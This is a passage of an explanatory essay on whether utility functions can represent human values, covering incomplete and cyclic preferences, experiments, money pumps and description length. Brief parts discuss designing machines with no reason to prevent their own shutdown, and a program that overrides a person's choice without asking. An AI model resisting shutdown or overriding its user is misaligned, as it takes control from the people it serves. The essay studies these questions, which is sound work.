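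Dealers like this are rare, so few people will ever lose much money through cyclic preferences. A more realistic problem, which Tversky mentions, is that the order of comparisons can determine the result. If she compares a with c and then compares the winner with e, she ends up with e. If she starts with c and e, she ends up with a, and if she starts with a and e, she ends up with c. The ticket she leaves until last always wins. Anyone who tried to act on her values would have to choose an order, and her preferences give no reason to favour one.

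### Repairing a cycle

A real cycle of preferences rules out a utility function, but cycles are probably not the main obstacle to representing human values. Experimenters have struggled to produce stable cycles, even with gambles designed for the purpose. Most of Tversky's subjects agreed that preferences should be transitive, and he cites evidence that people tend to revise their choices when they see that those choices form a cycle. If someone regards her cycle as a mistake, a utility function that leaves it out may represent her values better than her actual choices do.

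Reversing any one of the three comparisons between a, c and e would remove the cycle, but each reversal puts a different ticket at the top. The money pump gives her a reason to change her preferences but doesn't determine which one she should give up. If she thinks it over and still endorses all three, as Temkin believes people reasonably may in some cases, then no utility function can represent her values.

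## Do people's values rank every pair of options?

Someone who reverses one of her preferences to remove a cycle still needs a view about every pair of options before a utility function can represent her preferences.

Long before the promotion, Nadia had places at an engineering school and at a conservatory, where she would have trained as a cellist. She thought about both careers for months and preferred neither. The small-improvement argument suggests that it can be a mistake to conclude from this that she was indifferent and give the two careers the same utility.

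### A slightly better career

Suppose the engineering school now offers Nadia a $500 scholarship.

1. She prefers neither engineering nor music to the other.
2. She prefers engineering with the scholarship to engineering without it.
3. She still doesn't prefer engineering with the scholarship to music, because $500 is too little to settle what to do with her life.
4. Suppose she was indifferent between engineering and music. Engineering with the scholarship is at least as good as engineering without it, which is at least as good as music. By transitivity, engineering with the scholarship is at least as good as music.
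5. Since she doesn't prefer it to music (step 3), music must also be at least as good as engineering with the scholarship. But engineering without the scholarship is at least as good as music, so by transitivity it is at least as good as engineering with the scholarship. This contradicts step 2, so she was not indifferent.

If engineering and music both had a utility of 5, the scholarship would raise engineering above 5, and so above music. Nadia instead has a preferential gap, as in Fishburn's example of the sum for a project.

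The argument relies on indifference being transitive, but it wasn't for the coffee drinker who couldn't taste a single grain of sugar. Nadia, too, may prefer one career to another only if it scores more than 1 higher. If engineering scores 0, music 0.6 and engineering with the scholarship 1.2, she will prefer engineering with the scholarship to engineering without it, but have no preference between music and either of them.

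A second improvement can test this explanation. If she also clearly prefers a $1,000 scholarship to a $500 one, the extra $500 must add more than 1 again, so engineering with $1,000 scores more than 2. Music can't score within 1 of both that and 0, so she would have to prefer engineering with $1,000 to music, or music to engineering with no scholarship. If she has neither preference, a fixed threshold doesn't explain her case. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness.

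### Why might neither career be better?

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026) concludes in *The Specification Trap* that if Berlin is right, "no consistent utility function can represent human values completely". Whether this follows depends on what "no common measure" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers call two things incommensurable when they lack a cardinal scale. For example, oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast even if nobody can say how much better. An ordinal utility function can still represent that ranking. Others, including Joseph Raz, call two things incommensurable only when they cannot even be ranked.

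Nadia ranked her four outcomes without a unit for comparing honesty with health. Berlin's view therefore rules out a utility function only if the conflict between values leaves some pairs of options unranked.

Raz thought this does happen, and called the failure of a small improvement to settle a choice "the mark of incommensurability". The best case for his view is that more information often doesn't help. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he might find neither option better. On this view, there are no correct weights to discover, so anyone who gives the two options numbers has to invent the weights, and a single utility function would misrepresent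 his values.

In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) agrees that in such cases neither option is better and the two aren't equally good, but argues that they can still be compared. She defends a fourth relation, being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo can illustrate her chaining argument. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable. A series of imaginary sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the terrible one to Michelangelo. If one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

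Parity also explains why people deliberate about hard choices and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one option. But parity, like any other preferential gap, rules out a utility function.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether the chaining argument is a sorites, like the argument that a single grain is a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. The comparison is troubling for Chang because, if "comparable" is a vague word, many small steps can lead from a true claim to a false one.

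John Broome thinks vagueness explains the hard cases themselves. Suppose Nadia could be offered an engineering place with a scholarship of anything from nothing to $10 million. She might find music better than engineering with no scholarship and a large debt, but worse than engineering with $10 million. For some range of scholarships in between, neither answer seems right. Broome holds that it is then indeterminate which career is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

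Broome's argument starts from the observation that the zone has no sharp edges. Suppose that inside the zone it is definitely false that either career is better. Near its upper edge, it would then be false that music is better, but not definitely false that engineering is better. Broome thinks this imbalance makes engineering better, which would mean the edge was sharp after all. He concludes that if the edges are blurred, no such zone can lie between them. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle that such an imbalance settles which option is better.

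If Broome is right, each way of making "better" precise produces a complete ranking, which can have its own utility function. None of these functions is more correct than the others, so Nadia's values fit many functions equally well rather than fitting none.

Chang concedes that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but thinks hard choices differ from ordinary borderline cases. Once we stipulate that the man counts as bald, there is nothing left to find out, whereas Nadia may stipulate that music counts as "better" and still wonder which career to choose.

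According to a fourth account, one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and Nadia doesn't know which. Suppose she lifts two sacks and can't tell which is heavier. Adding a coin to one makes it heavier, but she still can't tell which weighs more. Both sacks have exact weights all the same. Likewise, the small-improvement argument may show only that she doesn't know how the careers rank, not that they have no ranking.

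*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) presents Chang's reply. Someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. She prefers the pie with whipped cream, but still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. She has tried all three and is the authority on her own tastes, so she doesn't seem to be missing any information. This reply is less convincing for careers, because nobody can live out both careers before choosing.

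Of the four accounts, only the ignorance account allows a single correct utility function. But that function would represent what is actually better by Nadia's values, not her present preferences. She hasn't judged either career to be at least as good as the other, so her preferences don't rank the two even if her values do.

### Does every choice reveal a preference?

Some economists would reply that Nadia had to choose something, since letting both deadlines pass would also be a choice. If choosing an option reveals that it is at least as good as the alternatives, then she ranks every pair she faces. This approach, known as revealed preference, leaves no gaps because, as Wang points out, it assumes from the start that preferences are complete.

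But people who are forced to choose may pick an option without judging it better, as when they grab the nearest sandwich. If Nadia tosses a coin and it lands on engineering, neither she nor anyone watching learns anything about which career is better.

Forced choices can also violate transitivity. Suppose Nadia's coin would have landed on music if the engineering school had offered the scholarship. She would then choose engineering over music, music over engineering with the scholarship, and engineering with the scholarship over engineering without it. These choices form a cycle, even though her actual preferences don't conflict. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that consumers with transitive but incomplete preferences may choose in cycles when forced to choose. Treating every choice as a preference would make Nadia's ranking complete but intransitive,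 so she still wouldn't have a utility function.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Experimenters who want to find pairs of options that people don't rank have to let them do something other than choose one. But someone who answers "either" may be indifferent, may have no ranking, or may like leaving the matter to chance, as the doctor with one kidney did.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered people bets that paid €15 if a ball drawn from an urn was the colour they had chosen. Urn A held 100 red and black balls in known proportions, and urn B held 100 in unknown proportions. Over 21 choices, the mix in urn A changed by five balls at a time. Each time, participants could pick an urn or say "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

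This design is a small-improvement test. Someone who is indifferent between the urns when Urn A has 40 winning balls should prefer Urn A when it has 45. Under standard theories of complete preferences, people should choose the indifferent answer at most once, but about half of the participants chose it several times. Hardly anyone did so when a sure payment replaced Urn B, which suggests that carelessness or an inability to notice small differences did not cause the pattern.

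Some of these people may have wanted to randomise. *Ranges of Randomization* reports that this preference is widespread, and it is compatible with a complete ranking. In a second experiment, published in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl therefore tested whether people would pay to randomise. About half of those who had shown the pattern, or roughly a quarter of all participants, behaved as if their preferences were incomplete. About a third of those who had shown it behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations.

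Participants may have had these gaps only because they didn't know the odds. All of them wanted the €15, so the experiment is weak evidence about conflicts between values. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to separate people's uncertainty about the odds from their uncertainty about what they want. They had 639 people compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. A computer program used their answers to choose between two new gambles for them, but ignored the pairs they said they couldn't rank.

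About 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Several results suggest that they distinguished this answer from a tie:

- When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% called the two exactly the same, and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.
- People tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between gambles with very different payoffs.
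- In a separate group of 200 people, 36% said they didn't know how to rank two gambles when each had a different unknown payoff. When the unknown payoff was the same in both gambles and the known payoffs matched too, only 3% said so.

Not knowing the odds explained few of the gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probabilities, 37% still reported a gap. Most gaps therefore seem to come from people's uncertainty about how much risk they want to take.

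Participants also made the same comparisons without the option to answer "same" or "don't know". They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported, and 95% of participants reversed at least one. Counting these reversals as hidden gaps in people's rankings, Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that up to 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. In support of this, people reversed themselves most often on the pairs that others said they couldn't rank. But someone with a complete ranking who makes occasional errors would also reverse herself most often on difficult pairs, so the 39% figure has much better support.

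The forced choices were also less consistent. Of these, 4.0% violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences when people could decline to rank a pair. Counting violations that involve ties raises the 1.7% to 3.3%, so forcing people to choose made only a modest difference.

Other experiments have let people avoid choosing. Nielsen and Rigotti describe one in which 35% of participants paid a small amount to postpone choosing a headset. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) found that, for most of those who postponed, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximisation. However, people may also postpone to get more time to think. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) instead let people select several items if they liked them equally. Incomplete preferences best explained the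 choices of 22% of participants.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's method because participants could not teach the program that they would rather randomise. Halevy and colleagues had 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and let them randomise between the bets. Participants also stated what chance of winning would make an ordinary lottery as good as each bet, and could give a range instead of a single number. The researchers then worked out which combinations of answers a person with complete preferences could give, even if she liked to hedge.

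Indifference could explain 32% of the cases in which people randomised, and hedging could explain another 38%. Halevy and colleagues treat the remaining 30%, which neither could explain, as the minimum share due to incomplete preferences.

They also compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles of almost the same areas. Participants picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they rated both bets at exactly 50% half of the time for the squares and only 18% of the time for the rectangles, and they gave ranges more often for the rectangles. Rectangles have two lengths to compare instead of one, so gaps seem to become more common when a comparison has more dimensions. These gaps were in judgments about size rather than values, but careers differ in far more ways than rectangles do.

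### Comparing whole lives

Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked about something closer to Nadia's problem. They had 2,050 Dutch adults compare their own income, health and social relations with a life that had perfect health and social relations but a lower income. Someone with €1,800 a month would first consider such a life with €900. If she preferred it, the income would drop to €450; if she preferred her own life, it would rise to €1,350. Each further answer halved the remaining range, and "Don't know" ended the questions.

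About 26% of respondents answered "Don't know" at some point, most of them within the first four rounds. Probably few of these answers were exact ties, because a tie could occur at only one income, and at this stage successive offers to someone with €1,800 were still more than €100 apart.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. People took longer over rounds that ended in "Don't know", which suggests that they were thinking rather than rushing. But those who found the questions unclear were more likely to give this answer. Burone and Decancq leave open whether respondents struggled with unfamiliar trade-offs, had not yet formed their preferences, or faced values that can't be compared.

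### What choice data leave out

Wang argues that data about behaviour rarely distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have had no preference until she thought it over. Her choice looks the same in each case. Repeating the choice may not help, since a person who picks each city half the time could be indifferent, uncertain or unable to rank them. Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, adds that without assuming completeness, it becomes computationally hard to check whether a set of choices fits any preference ordering.

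Wang examines AI agents that learn from such data or pursue several objectives at once. A self-driving car may combine safety, comfort and progress into one score, which makes every pair of routes comparable by design. Another method lists every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. This doesn't identify gaps either, because the list could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake if each serves a different objective, and nobody would find that choice hard. Wang concludes that agents designed in these ways cannot recognise hard choices, and suggests using several sets of weights and treating disagreement between them as a sign that a choice is hard.

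Wang doubts that most people, if asked directly whether two options are incommensurable, could distinguish this from indifference or uncertainty. Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that he is too pessimistic about indifference, since almost all their participants recognised an obvious tie. But participants also said "I don't know" when a payoff was missing, so that answer covers uncertainty as well as gaps in their preferences.

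A small improvement to one option also can't show whether a person's values don't rank the options or the person just doesn't know the ranking. If Nadia doesn't know which career is better, a $500 scholarship for one of them won't settle the question for her, whether or not it has an answer.

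## What can be done when some pairs have no ranking?

As long as Nadia has no ranking of engineering and music, no single utility function can represent her preferences. Someone who still wants to describe her values with utilities could supply the missing ranking for her, use several functions at once, or argue that she would rank every pair if she were rational.

### Filling in the gaps

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any transitive ranking with gaps can be extended to a complete, transitive one that keeps every existing preference. The proof is simple when there are finitely many options. If a person hasn't ranked two options, A and B, we can try declaring A better. This could cause a cycle only if her preferences already led from B to A through a chain of options, each at least as good as the next. But then, by transitivity, she would already rank B at least as good as A, so the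 pair wouldn't be a gap. We can therefore add the new preference and everything that follows from it by transitivity, and repeat until no gaps remain.

In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) takes this theorem to imply that any set of incomplete preferences fits at least one utility function. This is true for finitely many options, but with infinitely many, the completed ranking may, like Omar's, have no utility function.

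Richard Jeffrey, whose theory assigns values to propositions, thought that a rational person may have gaps in her preferences as long as they are coherently extendible, meaning that there is at least one way to fill in all the gaps without breaking the other rules of rational preference. This is a much weaker requirement than completeness, because she never has to fill them in. Even some intransitive preferences meet it. If she judges A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, but has no view about A and C, she violates transitivity, yet she could fix this by judging A at least as good as C. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only that no chain of "at least as good as" judgements that includes a strict preference leads back to its start.

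The trouble with completing a ranking is that there are usually many ways to do it. Suppose the conservatory might also offer Nadia $500. She prefers each career with a scholarship to the same career without one, but ranks none of the other four pairs. There are 13 complete and transitive rankings that keep her two preferences. Here are utilities for three of them:

| Option | Engineering first | Music first | Careers equal |
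|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering with $500 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Engineering | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Music with $500 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Music | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Each of these rankings adds four judgments that Nadia never made. If engineering comes first, she has to prefer it even when only the conservatory offers a scholarship. If the careers are equal, a $500 scholarship is enough to decide her career. The other ten rankings have the same problem, because each must place engineering above music, below it or level with it.

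Filling in the gaps does less harm if the aim is only to help her choose. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) dropped completeness and sought a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to any lottery she prefers, and equal expected utilities to lotteries she finds equally good. The reverse need not hold, so one lottery can have a higher expected utility than another without her preferring it. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that such a function is appealing because, if she maximises it, she will never pick a lottery when she prefers another one on offer.

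Such a function can be hard to find when there are infinitely many outcomes. Aumann (1964) corrected the original paper because one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the person's preferences, or if those preferences satisfy a stronger Archimedean condition.

### Several utility functions at once

We can give Nadia a set of utility functions instead of choosing one completion. A then counts as at least as good as B only if every function in the set gives A at least as high a number. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. In the example below, u₁ scores her options as if a secure career mattered most to her, and u₂ as if music did. Her options also include a compromise, a course in instrument making.

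| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 | 2 |
| Engineering with $500 | 11 | 3 |
| Music | 2 | 10 |
| Music with $500 | 3 | 11 |
| Instrument making | 5 | 5 |

Both functions score each career higher with the $500 scholarship, so she prefers each career with it. But the functions rank engineering and music differently, and $500 is too little to change this, so she has no ranking of the two careers with or without the scholarship. A scholarship that added 9 to both of engineering's scores would raise them to 19 and 11. Both functions would then rank engineering above music, and so would she.

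Every transitive ranking has a set of utility functions like this, whether or not it is complete. Each option's list in Mandler's method uses a 1 or a 0 to show whether that option is at least as good as each option. We can treat each position in the lists as a separate utility function. If A is at least as good as B, A has a 1 wherever B does, so no function ranks B higher. If A is not at least as good as B, the function for B gives A a 0 and B a 1. This works even for Omar's ranking, which has no single utility function.

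*Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) gives continuous utility representations for preferences that are "not too incomplete". *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) finds that the conditions for representing preferences with a set of utility functions are surprisingly weak, unless the set has to be finite. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal) works out when a finite set is enough.

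The standard reply to the complexity objection could therefore do without completeness if it used a set of utility functions instead of one. But this would weaken the reply, because a set with one function for every option only restates the ranking, and even a small set gives Nadia no answer when its functions rank her options differently.

### Gambling on a career

*Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) extended this approach to lotteries. If someone's preferences satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, a set of utility functions on outcomes can represent them. This means she judges one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

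Nadia has no preference between instrument making and either engineering or music, yet she prefers a coin toss between engineering and music to instrument making. Under both functions, the toss has an expected utility of (10 + 2)/2 = 6, while instrument making scores only 5.

Another puzzle arises when she doesn't know which option she is improving. Suppose a coin toss has determined which of two sealed envelopes contains the engineering place and which the music place, and someone adds $500 to the left one. The left envelope gives her the same chance of each career as the right one, plus $500, which seems a good reason to prefer it. But if she knew how the coin had landed, whichever way that was, she would have no preference between one career plus $500 and the other career.

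Under both functions, the left envelope has an expected utility of 7 and the right one 6, so according to the theory she should prefer the left. Francis and Gustafsson defend this answer in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. On the opposing view, she may take either envelope, because whichever one she takes is certain not to contain something she likes less than what is in the other. I think Francis and Gustafsson are right. The left envelope gives her a better chance of everything she wants, and the fact that she would have no preference if she knew how the coin had landed is a weak reason to give that up.

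### What one function leaves out

Suppose an adviser replaces Nadia's two functions with a weighted average, w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂, where w is between 0 and 1. With equal weights, engineering and music both score 6, and engineering with the scholarship scores 7. The adviser would conclude that $500 is enough to make engineering the better choice. A reader couldn't tell from the final scores that this conclusion comes from the choice of weights, while her preference for having the scholarship is real.

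The average also rules out an option Nadia might reasonably take. Without the scholarships, engineering scores 2 + 8w, music scores 10 − 8w, and instrument making scores 5. Engineering scores at least 6 when w is 1/2 or more, and music scores at least 6 when w is 1/2 or less. So no weight puts instrument making first, although she doesn't prefer either of the other careers to it.

If she is willing to toss a coin, she loses nothing when the adviser discards this option, because she prefers the toss to it. Evren shows that for a certain class of preferences, when every mixture of the available options is also available, the options that nothing else beats are exactly those that maximise some function in a suitable set. But few people would choose a career by tossing a coin, and if she won't, the adviser has discarded a good option.

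A set of utility functions can't represent circular preferences, because each function's ranking is transitive and so is the ranking they all share. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together, and notes that nobody has yet tested a model of choice under uncertainty that allows for both in the form the standard theories share.

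### Can gaps make a person worse off?

Neither approach would be needed if rationality required Nadia to rank every pair. Aumann doubted that it does, and *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes his remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage, Bewley and Mandler as others who argued that rationality does not require it.

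The main opposing argument is a money pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson later discussed. Nadia starts with the engineering place and its $500 scholarship.

1. Someone offers her the music place in exchange. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept.
2. Someone then offers her engineering without the scholarship in exchange for music. Again she has no preference, so she may accept.

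Nadia has lost $500 and gained nothing, even if she knew from the start that both offers were coming. Her preferences allow both trades, but she could also refuse either one without acting against them. Someone with circular preferences, by contrast, wants to make each trade when it comes.

Yudkowsky has argued that an agent that doesn't throw away things it wants will behave as if it had a consistent utility function. The argument is appealing here because Nadia would avoid this loss if she ranked the two careers and stuck to her ranking. People concerned about advanced AI have often cited "coherence theorems" to support this view, and inferred that highly capable machines will maximise expected utility.

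The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that there are no such theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows which preferences fit expected utility, but it isn't about losses, and neither are the theorems of Savage or of Bolker and Jeffrey. "Dutch book" theorems are about sure losses, but they restrict a person's beliefs about probabilities rather than her preferences. The complete class theorem is about strategies that do worse than another whatever happens, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

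That leaves money pumps, which are arguments rather than theorems because they rely on assumptions about how people choose. Thornley points out that even Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness.

A defender of Yudkowsky could accept all this and still say that a sensible agent would want to avoid losing $500 for nothing. Thornley therefore proposes that agents with gaps in their rankings never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, once Nadia has traded away engineering with the scholarship, she can't accept engineering without it, so she keeps the music place.

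This policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because she prefers A to B, so she must take C. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then she would also prefer A to C, and she would have kept A because she would have foreseen that turning it down could only lead to something worse.

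Resolute choice, by contrast, sometimes requires a person to take an option she likes less than another available option. Nadia uses the policy only to choose between two careers when she prefers neither to the other.

The policy does require Nadia to remember what she has turned down. Someone with a complete ranking could do equally well without remembering. That is a reason to build machines with complete preferences, but a much weaker reason for Nadia to invent a preference between engineering and music.

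### Do the gaps disappear in practice?

Sami Petersen develops a similar policy in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. From the plans that are still available and acceptable to it, an agent picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent who plans ahead in this way never follows a plan when it prefers another that was available, and extends the result to choices under uncertainty.

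Petersen was responding to *Why Not Subagents?*, in which John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that gaps lead agents to adopt strategies that are worse by their own preferences. In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that such an agent chooses a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences had no gaps.

Petersen replied that we can't treat a choice of plan as a preference. Nadia might choose music from a list that also includes engineering with and without the scholarship, then choose engineering with the scholarship if she saw the same list again. The small-improvement argument shows that we can't call her indifferent either. Petersen compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

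Wentworth also suggested treating the agent as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function, that might make deals with one another. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers Nadia gets. The heads offer would add 3 to u₁ and take 1 from u₂, and the tails offer would take 1 from u₁ and add 3 to u₂. If she refuses every offer that raises one function and lowers the other, she gains nothing. If she commits before the toss to accepting either offer, she expects to gain 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 under both functions.

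She should therefore accept at least one of the offers, although she has no preference about either on its own. This supports Wentworth's suspicion that planning ahead removes some of an agent's freedom, but it doesn't give her a complete ranking. Accepting only the first offer has expected gains of 3/2 and −1/2, and accepting only the second has −1/2 and 3/2. Neither plan is worse than accepting both, so she still has three plans to choose from. Petersen's rule would exclude only refusing both.

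Gaps can also close when new options come as a surprise. Suppose Nadia chooses music over engineering with the scholarship, expecting no further offers, and then gets an offer of engineering without the scholarship. Under the version of Petersen's rule for such cases, she has to keep music, although she could have chosen either music or engineering without the scholarship if she had never had the better offer.

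Petersen proves that this process has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as engineering places and music places, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. At least one option from each group then remains among those the agent may choose freely, however many surprises there are.

Petersen and Wentworth disagree partly because they want different things from a description of preferences. Thornley hopes to use gaps in preferences to design machines that have no reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown, while Wentworth cares about what such a machine would do once it had settled on a plan. A complete ranking that predicts the machine's actions might be good enough for Wentworth's purpose, but a ranking like that would misdescribe Nadia's values because it would be wrong about what she might have chosen instead.

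### Helping someone who has several utilities

Even if gaps in a person's rankings are rational, they can cause trouble for anyone trying to learn her values from her choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a program that uses a person's choices to learn what she wants and then proposes an action. The program can carry out the proposal, drop it, or let her decide.

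If she has one utility function and never makes mistakes, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the program knows her utility function for certain, letting her decide is never the best option, because she might reject a good proposal by accident.

Now suppose Nadia has two utility functions and has to choose even when they rank the options differently. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she averages them with weights that vary a little from one choice to the next. If she gives u₁ a weight of 0.55, engineering scores 6.4 and music 5.6, so she picks engineering. If she gives it a weight of 0.45, the scores are reversed and she picks music. She always picks engineering with the scholarship over engineering without it, because both functions rank it higher.

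A program that assumes she has a single utility function will wrongly treat her changes of mind as errors. If it puts her true weight at 0.55 with certainty, it will treat a choice of music as a mistake and enrol her in engineering without asking. She has done nothing irrational, but the program no longer leaves the decision to her because she had to answer a question she had no answer to.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting her say that she can't compare the two options, and having the program learn both functions. They prove that, with this approach, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives if she is rational. They also criticise the usual way of training chatbots because it makes people say which of two answers is better even when they can't compare them.

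The title of Benavoli and colleagues' paper claims that safety *requires* incomplete preferences, which is stronger than what they prove. By their own results, a program that is unsure of a person's utility function may still let her decide even if it thinks she makes mistakes. Allowing for gaps in her preferences also doesn't help if she does make mistakes and the program is certain what she wants, because letting her decide is then always worse than some alternative. But forced choices remove the guarantee that a rational person will keep control, and learning several utility functions restores it. She will probably have to answer more questions, though, since several functions are harder to learn than one and Benavoli and colleagues expect the program to turn to her more often.

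## How much information would a utility function for human values contain?

Suppose Nadia fills every gap in her ranking, so that a single utility function represents her preferences. A program acting on her behalf would need the function itself, not just a proof that it exists. Somebody would have to write the function down, or the program would have to learn it, and the difficulty of either depends partly on how long the function is. The existence proofs assign numbers to a ranking that is already complete, so if writing down the ranking would fill a library, writing down the utility function might too.

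### Counting rankings

We can measure the information in a ranking by counting the possible rankings. Three outcomes have 13 complete and transitive rankings: six without ties, three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last place, and one with all three tied. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities, so identifying one of the 13 rankings can take four answers. Identifying one of the 75 rankings of Nadia's four outcomes can take seven, and identifying one of the 102,247,563 rankings of ten outcomes can take 27.

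The number of possible outcomes doubles with each yes-or-no feature a person cares about, such as whether she was honest or whether she is healthy. With 20 such features, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes. If she ranks them without ties, any of the 1,048,576 could come first, any of the remaining 1,048,575 could come second, and so on. Specifying one of these rankings takes about 19.5 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes. With ten features, it would take fewer than 9,000 bits.

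Hardly any of these rankings can be described in far fewer than 19.5 million bits. There are fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than k bits, so fewer than one ranking in a thousand can have its description shortened by more than ten bits.

Some of the exceptions are very simple. Suppose an outcome's utility is the sum of fixed weights, one for each feature it has. Then 20 weights determine the answers to all 550 billion comparisons between two outcomes. At 64 bits per weight, they take up 1,280 bits, about 1/15,000 of what a typical ranking needs, even though both kinds of ranking have a utility function.

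A person's values can't be like a typical ranking of outcomes, because a brain couldn't store one. If outcomes differ in 100 yes-or-no features, a typical ranking of them would take about 10³² bits. A human brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between its cells, and even a thousand bits for each would come to only 10¹⁸ bits. If Nadia's brain determines how she would compare any two of these outcomes, her ranking must have a description far shorter than a list of the outcomes in order. That description could be as short as a few weights or as long as a complete description of her brain.

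### The shortest description

The standard measure of how far a description can shrink is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A very short program can produce a string of a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself can produce a record of a million coin tosses. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator from one language to another.

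For Nadia's values, the program would take any two outcomes and output how she ranks them. If there are finitely many outcomes, a few extra lines of code can turn this program into a utility function by counting outcomes, as in the existence proof. The count might take longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time.

So writing a ranking as a utility function adds almost nothing to the length of its description. If Nadia's values take a lot of information to describe, any other exact description of the same ranking, such as a moral code that settled every comparison, would be about as long. Length alone is therefore no reason to prefer another format to a utility function.

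No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suppose a program of a million bits could. A slightly longer program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above ten million bits, and print that string. But the string would then have a program of little more than a million bits, contradicting its supposed complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a related result, that any given system of axioms can prove lower bounds on complexity only up to a certain size.

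This makes disputes about the complexity of human values lopsided. A short program that got every comparison right would prove that values are simple. People who think values are complex can point to the failure of every short program so far, but they can't expect a proof that none exists.

### Twenty questions

Mandler argues that the existence of a utility function is a poor test of whether a preference has a concise representation, though economists have long treated it as the sign of one. Omar's original ranking has no utility function, yet it can be written in one line as "more liberty first, then more welfare". A patternless ranking of a million outcomes does have one, even though the ranking takes megabytes to write down.

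Mandler instead counts the yes-or-no criteria that a ranking requires. A person consults the criteria in a fixed order, and the first one that separates two outcomes decides between them. Nadia needs only two for the four outcomes in her table:

1. Is she both honest and healthy?
2. Did she get the promotion without lying?

The first criterion ranks the honest promotion and the old job above the other two outcomes. The second ranks the honest promotion above the old job, and the promotion with illness above the promotion by a lie.

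Since k criteria can distinguish at most 2ᵏ ranks, a ranking with n ranks needs at least log₂ n criteria, rounded up. Mandler shows that this number is always enough. We can number the ranks from zero at the bottom and write each number in binary. The first criterion is whether the first digit is 1, the second is whether the second digit is 1, and so on. Twenty criteria are therefore enough for 1,048,576 ranks.

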